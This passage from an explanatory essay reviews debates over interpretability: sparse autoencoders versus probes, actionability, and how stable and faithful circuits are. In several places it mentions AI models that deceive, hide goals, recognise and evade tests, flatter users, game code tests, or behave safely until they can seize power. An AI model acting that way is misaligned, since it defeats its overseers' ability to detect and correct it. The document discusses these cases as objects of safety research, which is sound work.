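Twelve researchers, most of them at universities, propose a broader version of the same standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026). They call work actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. The goal can be safety, a more accurate model, or better judgement by doctors about when to trust a model.

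They rate work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well the researchers have tested whether the action helps. If researchers describe exactly how to use a circuit to improve training but never try it, their work is high on concreteness and low on validation. Methods for editing facts stored in a model can be high on both, because their developers specify which weights to change and measure the results.

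Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often grade "on a curve" by comparing their methods only with one another. A new way of steering with SAEs might beat every older one and still do worse than a well-written prompt. They want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and to check that an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact. They would judge explanations meant for people by whether those people make better decisions with them, and earlier studies suggest that explanations don't reliably help. The group admits that many lines of interpretability research still lack decisive evidence that they beat the alternatives.

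They also regard a successful application as evidence that an insight is true and not an artefact of the analysis. This inference is reasonable but limited, because subtracting a vector can reliably change a model's behaviour even if the researcher's description of the vector is wrong.

### When the task replaces the goal

A proxy task may stop tracking the goal once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark full of these admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team recommends continuing to look for ways in which the task might not match the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the task if necessary. These checks will catch the failures that someone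 thinks of, but they help less with differences between present and future models that nobody has anticipated.

One commenter on the post described a plausible case in which comparing methods today could favour one that will soon fail. Researchers can sometimes extract a model's secrets by writing the opening words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue, but this may work only because current models don't recognise the trick. The commenter suggested training models to recognise it and rerunning the comparison. One reply was that such models are acceptable for testing a narrow, expected behaviour, but real ones are preferable where possible because findings from an artificial model may not generalise.

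Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), worries that judging methods by their usefulness will crowd out understanding, even if the tasks are well chosen. A method can improve a safety score and teach researchers nothing about the model, or reveal something real without beating a simple baseline. If projects continue only when they score well, the second kind of work will disappear. Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to describe activations in words. Anthropic warns that the descriptions may include things the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of a description. Yogesh concludes that the method doesn't provide mechanistic understanding and may also be unreliable for monitoring. The warning supports the first conclusion better than the second, since a monitor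 can make mistakes and still be useful. Comparing the method with other monitors could show how useful it is.

The pragmatists reply that a task can itself test understanding. In one study they cite, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to discover it. The test was imperfect because those researchers also received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, and some of the solutions required only a clever search of that dataset.

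### Curiosity and basic science

Another objection is that researchers can rarely predict what basic science will be good for. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in the discussion of the post that Newton and Darwin could not have forecast how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Asking every project how it will have an impact within ten years could steer people away from the most important discoveries. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the March 2025 post on SAEs, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks such work can reduce the risks from AI should generally favour it.

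Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, uses the history of Venetian glass to argue for basic science. By 1600, craftsmen on Murano were grinding fine glass into spectacles, work that Bau compares to pragmatic interpretability. Galileo used the same glass to build a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate how it could pick out distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical purpose, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau sees a similar opportunity in AI, because people can now take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is. He thinks that question deserves study even if the answer has no use.

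A reader objected that Galileo was hoping to shed light on a long-running debate about the planets, rather than being idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The story also partly supports the pragmatists, because the telescope had already proved better than the naked eye at spotting ships before anyone relied on it for astronomy. And famous successes can't show how many equally curious projects failed.

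Interpretability research can also become useful later, as a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues did. It proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that looks up stored facts. Orgad and colleagues say it recommended no particular action, yet it helped to inspire the methods for editing facts. They accept Bau's argument for curiosity-driven research and say that actionability is a standard for the field as a whole, which not every paper must meet.

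The Google DeepMind team accepts much of the objection too. Its members agree that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, though they disagree about how much. Their claim is about what one more researcher should do. They expect basic science to attract too many people because it is so appealing, and they think researchers more often persist too long with an unproductive idea than give up too early. They therefore recommend exploring freely for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then looking for an objective test of whatever turned up. Researchers can continue after that, but they recommend making it a deliberate decision.

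Even this may be too strict for some successful projects. Lindsey's group finds objective tasks useful at the end of a project but not much help before then. One project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent it. Until then, they could not ask whether steering along that direction made the model harder to manipulate. The Google DeepMind team credits such results partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot to find. It doubts that most researchers can rely on either.

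### The ambitious programme

Some researchers still want to understand neural networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a personal essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, gives perhaps the strongest recent statement of that aim. Gao compares behavioural experiments on a model to debugging a program by making it print messages, which gives only a small clue each time. Gao likens looking inside the model to using a proper debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. This would matter most when a scheming model behaves the same way as one that is not scheming.

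Gao also argues that understanding will outlast tricks that happen to work. AGI will probably differ a lot from current models, and someone who doesn't know why a safety technique works can't know when it will stop working. Another supporter of the programme added that training models against the signals from interpretability tools gives the models an incentive to hide what the tools detect, whereas a deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause.

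Gao argues that the ambitious programme does have feedback. One test is to write an explanation of when each latent or neuron is active, replace the real activations with those the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work towards the stricter ones. Gao sees progress in how much smaller circuits have become. A 2022 circuit needed more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in small models it had trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the techniques could be extended to existing models.

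The first reply to the essay questioned whether full understanding is a coherent goal. The commenter argued that a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that being certain of even one answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If the aim is only better evidence than other methods provide, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still liked most of the research Gao described and thought it more likely than pragmatic work to remain relevant to very different systems. The Google DeepMind team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably solved an important task.

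Newer results are somewhat encouraging for the ambitious side. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) summarised work by the company Goodfire suggesting that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, and automatically written descriptions could predict when neurons would be active. It is unclear whether this holds for the leading laboratories' models, whose designs are not public. A pragmatist would also ask what is lost in that 2.9%, and what anyone can do with the descriptions.

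### Defending the field while criticising a tool

A researcher can report poor results for SAEs and still support interpretability research. Christopher Potts of Stanford co-authored AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and other simple methods steered models better than SAEs did. A few months later, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defended the field against its critics and called it a personal favourite among research areas.

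Some critics say that large networks are too complex to explain. Potts replies that people designed these systems and can inspect every part of them, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on. Others say that interpretability has never improved a model. Potts points to the discovery of induction heads, which led to better versions of a rival type of language model, and to a 2013 method for visualising image networks, which helped its inventors build a record-setting network. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. This broad definition makes it easy to show that the field has been useful, but that is weaker evidence that SAEs or circuits have been.

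On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find or correct the problem. Potts wrote this in August 2025, before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which is a better example of how studying a model's internals can help with safety, though the method was a simple vector. Potts concluded that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely mainly on aggressive behavioural testing for now, and invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

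## The counter-charge: the tests measured the wrong property

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from SAEs in March 2025, Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, questioned the evidence behind the decision. He agreed that researchers should test interpretability on practical tasks against strong baselines, but he thought the team had chosen its tasks badly and that the poor results showed less about SAEs than the team believed. His objection applies equally to a safety laboratory's experiment on harmful requests and to academic probing studies, so this part of the dispute is not between safety researchers and universities.

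### What sparse probing tests

The Google DeepMind team trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A probe can learn real signs of harmful intent, patterns that happen to correlate with the labels, or noise. With enough data it easily avoids fitting the noise, so its success on new jailbreaks depends on whether it learned the real signs or the accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to be better at learning the real signs. They assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would give each concept its own latent or small group of latents. A probe limited to a few latents would then learn these concepts and have little room for accidental patterns.

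Dense probes did better, and Neel Nanda took this as evidence against the SAEs. Researchers had hoped that SAEs would find unanticipated concepts, represent each one crisply and ideally leave nothing out. Nanda argued that a crisp and complete decomposition should have worked better on this task.

Marks disagreed, arguing that the experiment tested a different hypothesis: that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought the arguments for this hypothesis were somewhat weak. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents with nothing missing, he wrote, a probe on a few of them might not generalise much better than a dense probe.

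The arithmetic of an SAE probe supports him. Before the threshold, the strength of latent *j* is a weighted sum of the activation, *w_j · x + b_j*. If the probe gives weight $v_j$ to each latent in its chosen set *S*, and all of them are active, its score is

$$\sum_{j \in S} v_j\,(w_j \cdot x + b_j) = \Big(\sum_{j \in S} v_j w_j\Big) \cdot x + \text{constant}$$

The thresholds are the only part of an SAE probe that a dense probe cannot reproduce. Without them, the SAE probe computes a weighted sum of the activation, which a dense probe could also learn. Any advantage the SAE probe has must come mainly from having fewer options during training.

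Restricting a probe to a few latents can also hurt its performance. Suppose a perfect SAE has 40 latents for different kinds of harm, such as poisoning, fraud and stalking. A probe restricted to 16 latents has none for the other 24 kinds, whereas a dense probe can use traces of all 40. A probe can also rely on accidental patterns in the data, even if each latent is perfect. When Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only the harmless dataset contained questions. A latent that responds precisely to question marks is a success for the SAE, but a probe that relies on it will misjudge a harmful question.

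Smith and colleagues conceded much of this in their original post, writing that they had become a lot more confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. Still, their results do provide some evidence of SAE quality. Their first SAEs were trained without the model's own chat replies. Further training on chats made the best single latent significantly better at detecting harmful intent, though still worse than the dense probe. Sparse probing can therefore show that one SAE captures a concept better than another, even if a comparison with dense probes cannot show how far either is from perfect. The team also trained probes on the activations reconstructed by the SAEs, which avoids the restriction to a few latents. These probes generally did slightly worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAEs had lost some relevant information.

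### When a probe counts as interpretability

Marks uses "interpretability" for techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. A linear probe used only as a classifier does not qualify, because using it that way doesn't require knowing what its direction means. By this definition, when such a probe outperforms an SAE, the result is a win for ordinary machine learning.

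Marks acknowledges that this makes the result worse for the field. When an obvious method from outside interpretability wins, he thinks researchers should conclude that interpretability in general is less necessary than they had believed, not just that SAEs are a poor version of it. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind post, largely accepted this and said he had lowered his expectations of interpretability in general. He added that SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment in them.

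Under Marks's definition, whether a probe counts as an interpretability technique depends on how it is used. Kantamneni and colleagues read the texts on which a linear probe scored highest to see what it had learned, and found accidental patterns in the data that had seemed to require an SAE to detect. Because they were using the probe to understand something, Marks counts it as arguably an interpretability technique, and the result moves credit from SAEs to another tool in the same field.

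Someone who only needs to detect harmful requests can ignore the definition and use whichever method works best. The definition matters more for deciding what the contest compared. The SAE probes didn't involve human understanding either, because an automatic procedure chose their latents. Marks would accept a test in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use.

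Smith and colleagues had done something close to this before comparing the probes. Once they found the question-mark latent, they removed the accidental differences from the dataset, which helped the dense probe as well as the SAE probe. They admitted that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs. The final scores did not measure what human inspection had contributed, because both methods had benefited from it. But the team thought it could probably have found the same patterns without an SAE, given more time.

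### Problems that show in behaviour

Marks's broader argument depends on the idea of a behavioural property, one that people can determine from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Examples include whether a model follows instructions, flatters its users or passes an exam. Researchers can't determine from inputs and outputs alone whether a model believes its own answer or has reasoned its way to a convenient one, though they might get some evidence by asking the same question in many different ways.

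The standard way to fix a model's bad behaviour is to collect inputs, label the outputs as good or bad, and train the model to produce the good ones. Marks therefore expects interpretability to lose to this method whenever a bad behaviour is easy to provoke and easy to recognise. For example, a researcher who wants to reduce flattery by steering might collect flattering and candid replies and calculate a vector from the difference between their activations, but the researcher could also fine-tune the model on those replies. Marks makes much the same argument about building accurate classifiers and making models resist jailbreaks. By this reasoning, steering and classification with good labels are poor tests of what interpretability can add.

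Here he argues that interpretability has to lead to better behaviour eventually, and he does not value understanding for its own sake. He points out that most people would choose an AI doctor that is right 99% of the time over a fully interpretable one that is right 95% of the time. He expects interpretability to improve behaviour where something prevents the standard method from working.

One obstacle is that people may be unable to judge the behaviour they see. A model might write code that passes its tests by exploiting a loophole too subtle for reviewers to notice. If the model internally represents that it is cheating but its answers do not disclose this, a tool that reads the representation from its activations could help. Another obstacle is that the necessary data may be unavailable.

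### The X-ray example

Suppose developers want to train a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. All their images of pneumonia come from hospital A, and all their images of healthy lungs come from hospital B. Let *p* be 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and let *h* be 1 if the image comes from hospital A and 0 otherwise. A simple classifier could combine the two:

$$s = a\,p + b\,h$$

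In the training data *p* always equals *h*, so the score *ap* + *bh* simplifies to (*a* + *b*)*p*. A classifier that uses only the lungs (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) therefore gives every image the same score as one that uses only signs of the hospital (*a* = 0, *b* = 1). Both have an AUC of 1 on the training images and on held-out images from the same source, so collecting more such images would not help tell them apart.

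When both hospitals supply equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the classifier that uses the lungs still has an AUC of 1, but the one that identifies the hospital drops to 0.5. A classifier with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7 gives a healthy patient at hospital A a score of 0.7 and a sick patient at hospital B a score of 0.3. It ranks those two wrongly but ranks the other three pairs of a sick and a healthy patient correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

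Interpretability could help if a person can see which concepts the classifier is using. One latent might respond to a label that hospital A prints in the corner of its images, and another to cloudy patches in the lungs. Removing the label latent amounts to setting *b* to zero, and it requires no images of healthy patients from hospital A. Marks calls this kind of check cognitive oversight, because a person judges the model by how it reaches its answers. This works only if the network represents the two concepts separately and the person describes them correctly. If one latent mixes the printed label with the cloudy patches, removing it could destroy the useful signal too.

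### Fair fights

Marks demands practical tests as firmly as Google DeepMind does. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he worries that findings can be illusory, or true but unimportant. He imagines a researcher discovering that a numerical quirk makes GPT-2's vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times too long, a correct but useless finding. He also compares the field with neuroscience, which as far as he knows has never inspired a truth serum more effective than alcohol. It is hard to tell from this whether neuroscientists are close to producing a better one. Solving a problem that no other method can solve, even a toy problem, is some evidence that a field is close to practical use.

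He recommends a "fair fight", in which the baselines get the same access and data as the interpretability method. If researchers use a model's activations and a set of honest answers to make it more honest, they should also try instructing it to be honest, showing it the answers as examples and fine-tuning it on them. They have to beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one they know of. In a "no holds barred" comparison, competitors may also obtain whatever the task assumed was unavailable. In the X-ray case, they could pay to collect images of healthy patients from hospital A, and would probably win.

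Marks thinks that winning a fair fight is enough to show that an insight is real. He treats whether the problem will arise in practice as a separate question, which he would answer partly by argument. This gives researchers some room to choose rules that exclude their strongest competitors. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post doubted that the problem would come up if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Marks himself says that, outside research, people should usually try to get better data first.

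His case is stronger where no amount of effort would produce the data. A model might behave well until it is certain that it can seize power, and treat every opportunity that looks staged as a test. Its developers could not find an input on which it behaves differently from a safe model. Or a model might report what it thinks people believe rather than what it believes. People can ask questions on which the two differ, but if they don't know the right answer, they can't tell which one they are getting.

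The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Google DeepMind describes was a milder case, because the model had recognised Anthropic's behavioural tests. It supports Marks's claim about where interpretability can help, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful, since a simple steering vector was enough.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Other defenders of SAEs make a different distinction. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. In a probing or steering test, the researcher names a concept, such as basketball players or the Golden Gate Bridge, and tests whether the method can detect or produce it. In a discovery task, the researcher uses the method to find out which concept is relevant. For example, a researcher who asks what makes people click on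 headlines may find that surprise does. Surprise is a familiar idea, but the researcher did not know beforehand that it affected clicks.

Their main example is Movva and others' method of generating hypotheses. The researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of texts, pick the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, counting short phrases or using standard methods for finding topics, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

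Their other main example comes from work at Anthropic using close relatives of SAEs. A model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", then a second line ending in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Interventions supported this.

Peng and colleagues explain why an imperfect tool can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a latent is active on only 60% of headlines about protests. It would be an unreliable detector, but it could still give a researcher the idea that protests matter. The researcher could then test the idea without the latent by labeling the headlines directly. A bad suggestion would fail that test, whereas in detection and steering an unreliable latent does direct harm.

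This is a good reason to expect SAEs to do better at discovery, but they have also had some success at acting on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which removing SAE latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a growing number of such positive results and say they do not mean to rule SAEs out for these tasks.

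There are exceptions on the discovery side too. Finding unexpected patterns in a dataset is clearly discovery, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods that did not use SAEs. They also matched SAEs at detecting poor-quality data. SAEs were therefore useful for discovery but not necessary. For the rhyming example, Peng and colleagues cite the interventions as support but no comparison with another method.

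SAEs can also succeed at discovery without helping safety researchers. Researchers who use an SAE to find out why people click on headlines learn about headlines and readers, but may learn nothing about how a language model works. Smith and colleagues noticed that SAEs had helped them as much with investigating datasets as with investigating models. Peng and colleagues welcome such uses and suggest applying SAEs to medical records and court hearings. Some of their examples are closer to AI safety, such as an SAE analysis of people's ratings of chatbot replies, which showed that raters often preferred toxic ones.

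Peng's group and Marks would treat the X-ray problem differently. Once someone suspects the classifier recognises the hospital, removing that cue means acting on a known concept, so Peng's group would expect SAEs to have no special advantage. For Marks, the problem is close to an ideal test because nobody has the data to train a competing method. He estimates that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's reasoning without data that isolates that reasoning.

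The regular-expression result fits Marks's view better, because the researchers had few labels. But a shortage of labels alone does not give SAEs an advantage. Peng and colleagues note that Kantamneni's group also tested scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data, and that SAE probes did not outperform ordinary ones in any of these settings. Marks could answer that nobody used their understanding of the latents in those tests either.

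### Nanda's replies

Nanda defended detecting harmful intent as a fair test. He told Marks that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, including this one. This is a strong reply to anyone promoting SAEs as practical monitors, but it has less force against Marks, who did not expect interpretability to have an advantage on that task.

Nanda also said he would have been happy if SAEs had done slightly worse than linear probes, but the large gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts. He acknowledged, as the team's post had, that harmful intent might not be one of the model's own concepts. A commenter suggested that the model might instead have its own notion of harm that usually, but not always, agrees with the dataset's labels. An SAE that captured this notion exactly would score worse than a probe trained on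 the labels, though it would describe the model more accurately. Restricting a probe to a few latents could also produce a gap, even if the model's concept matched the labels. The gap is therefore good evidence that these SAE probes detected harmful intent poorly, but weaker evidence about why.

His most general argument was that if SAEs were such an advance, it "should not be this hard to find good use cases". He relied on the overall record, as the team's post did. He said his team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent result. Marks accepted much of that record as evidence. He agreed that poor reconstruction and unclear latents count against SAEs in particular, but thought several of the failed applications should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole.

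How much a series of failures proves depends on which tasks were tested. Marks thought researchers had mostly chosen the wrong ones. Nanda conceded that the choice could have been much better and asked for suggestions, particularly for tasks that involve debugging or understanding a model. He also said that most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery. He leaned towards making discovery the field's central focus but saw good arguments on both sides.

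Another commenter compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way of sorting unlabelled data into groups. Such methods are useful for a first look, but once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method trained on labels will probably work better. This is close to Peng and colleagues' position, but the commenter also questioned whether SAEs are the best way to generate hypotheses. Some alternatives need no access to a model's activations and avoid the large amount of compute needed up front to train an SAE.

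### What would count as failure

If defenders can always say that a failed test was the wrong test, no result will count against their method. The timing raises this concern, because Marks published his rule about behavioural problems after the negative results had appeared, and Peng and colleagues were sorting results they already knew. Either rule would be more convincing if it correctly predicted new results.

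The charge applies less to Marks, who had been looking for settings that favour interpretability before the dispute began. In April 2024 he said a core thesis of his research was that even a poor understanding of a model might already be enough for safety applications. He still holds that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. This view is close to the reasoning Google DeepMind used against SAEs, and it prevents him from blaming every failure on immature tools. He also grants that people who hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts have good reason to be disappointed.

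Marks has also said what would count against one of his own methods, SHIFT, which uses SAE latents to remove gender cues from a classifier of professions. SHIFT worked about as well as deleting gendered words from the text. Marks conceded this and proposed comparing the two on tasks where deleting words is not enough. If SHIFT did no better than deletion there, it would be little more than an elaborate way of deleting words. He said the existing evidence that it would do better was very weak.

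For Peng and colleagues, the corresponding failure would be a fair comparison in which prompting a language model, or another method that needs little compute, produced just as many hypotheses that held up on new data. They have already named such baselines, which will become harder to beat as language models improve.

It is harder to agree on a test of whether SAEs capture a model's own concepts. The commenter who distinguished between the model's notion of harm and the dataset's suggested using SAE latents to predict the model's future behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read. If the latents did badly at that, a mismatch between the two notions could not explain the result. But refusals are easy to observe and label, so Marks could still argue that ordinary machine learning should be expected to do better.

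The applications that Marks values most are the hardest to test. If a dangerous model and a safe one behave identically on every available input, nobody can check whether a tool has told them apart correctly. Researchers can get around this by planting a known secret in a model through training, as Marks and colleagues did in their auditing game. But a tool that finds a planted secret may miss one that a model developed on its own.

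## Whether circuits hold beyond the examples they were found on

Researchers find a circuit using a particular set of prompts and a particular method of knocking out components. If other reasonable choices would have produced a different circuit, the one they found may reflect their choices more than how the model works.

### A circuit traced by hand

The most studied circuit in a language model is for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". To explain how it does so, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher raw score than the wrong one on 99.3% of these prompts, and the average difference across all prompts was 3.56.

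They started at the output and worked backwards. At each step they took one attention head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names and substituted it for what the head normally sent to the parts of the circuit they had already found. If the margin between the two names dropped sharply, they added the head to the circuit.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and the explanation of how it works has three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others carry this information to the last token, where it steers attention away from "John". The "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

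The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's margin with everything else knocked out, but Wang and colleagues did not consider this enough. When they removed all the name movers, the margin fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without those backups also came close to the full model's margin, so a faithful circuit can be missing parts that matter. They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the heads were chosen at random, but the paper reported that the circuit failed its hardest test of completeness, in which a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the margins differ by as much as 3.09.

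The explanation also predicted that repeating both names would confuse the model, because the model was thought to rely on spotting the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This result supports the general account on prompts unlike the original templates. It supports the exact list of heads less strongly, because some heads behaved on the new prompts in ways the analysis had not covered. The researchers also acknowledged that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

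### Finding circuits automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so later researchers automated the search. They treat the model as a graph, in which the nodes are attention heads and other components and the edges are the connections between them. Many methods score each edge by causal mediation analysis, which here means activation patching applied to one edge at a time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score of an edge *e* as

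$$S(e) = Y(x,\ m_e(x')) - Y(x,\ m_e(x))$$

where *x* is the original prompt, *x′* an altered one, $m_e$ the value the edge carries, and *Y* a measure of the output, such as the margin between two names. If the replacement lowers the margin from 3.5 to 2.9, the edge scores −0.6.

An exact calculation takes two runs of the model for every edge and every prompt. For 80,000 edges and 1,000 prompts, that is 160 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment with an estimate, the change in the activation times the gradient:

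$$S(e) \approx \big(m_e(x') - m_e(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial m_e}$$

Suppose the value on an edge changes from 2 to 5, and the gradient is −0.2, meaning that the margin falls by 0.2 for each unit of increase. The estimated change in the margin is 3 × −0.2 = −0.6. The method is fast because a computer can calculate the gradients for all edges together, but the estimate is exact only if the gradient is constant from 2 to 5. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points along the way. Researchers then average each edge's scores over the prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

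ACDC, another automatic method, patches edges one at a time instead of using gradients. It works back from the output and deletes an edge if patching it changes the output by less than a chosen threshold.

### How much the circuits change

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits found with EAP and its variants depend on the data and settings. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and "Greater-Than", in which the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

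They compared circuits by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have 150 different edges in total, so their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

One test used 100 new datasets, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. Circuits found on these datasets had an average overlap of 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. The average overlap was 0.79 with freshly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. The paraphrasing figure leaves out the verb task, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two.

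Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On Greater-Than, one combination of settings produced a 10-edge circuit for the instruction-tuned Llama model, and another produced a 28-edge circuit. Each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, yet the two shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.09. A pair of circuits on IOI had an even lower overlap, 0.07, but this is less informative because neither circuit explained the behaviour. They had nine and six edges, and each gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

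The instability begins with the edge scores used to select a circuit. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces a standard deviation of half the mean to a standard error of about 5% of the mean. But many edges may score close to the cutoff for inclusion, where even a small error can move them in or out of the circuit.

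Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They acknowledge that this measure counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by changeable minor edges. Their circuits from the resampled datasets were also often poor copies of the model, disagreeing with it on 44% of prompts on average, so it is hard to tell how unstable a good circuit would be.

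### Faithfulness depends on the test

A circuit's faithfulness score can change a great deal even if the circuit stays the same. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the procedure. They knocked out edges instead of whole heads, used values from a single altered prompt instead of an average over many, or ignored the token positions specified in the original circuit. The original score was 87%, but other combinations of these choices gave scores below 0% or above 100%. A negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name, while a score above 100% means it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

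The result also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose the full model's margin is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's margin is 2 on both. The circuit's average margin is 2 and the model's is 2.5, so the circuit recovers 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found that these percentages varied widely between individual IOI prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts.

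Part of this sensitivity arises because researchers don't specify clearly which task a circuit is supposed to perform. Setting a head's output to zero removes even the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with its average over similar prompts, or using activation patching, keeps what the prompts have in common. Zeroing therefore tests a circuit for a different task than the other two methods do. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on two tiny models that other researchers had built by hand from known programs. Automatic methods had seemed to miss parts of the correct circuits, but they recovered them perfectly when researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuits and to search for them.

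*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. After the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. Every edge in the circuit should be less dispensable than edges added at random.

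Of the six circuits Shi and colleagues tested, only the two from hand-built models passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed two, and one for completing Python documentation passed one. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

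Both circuits were, however, significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. They therefore contain real information about GPT-2, even though they are not complete and minimal accounts of it. Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often those tests miss a real difference.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

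Non-identifiability means that more than one explanation fits equally well, as with the redundant units *A* and *B* described earlier. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for it in trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

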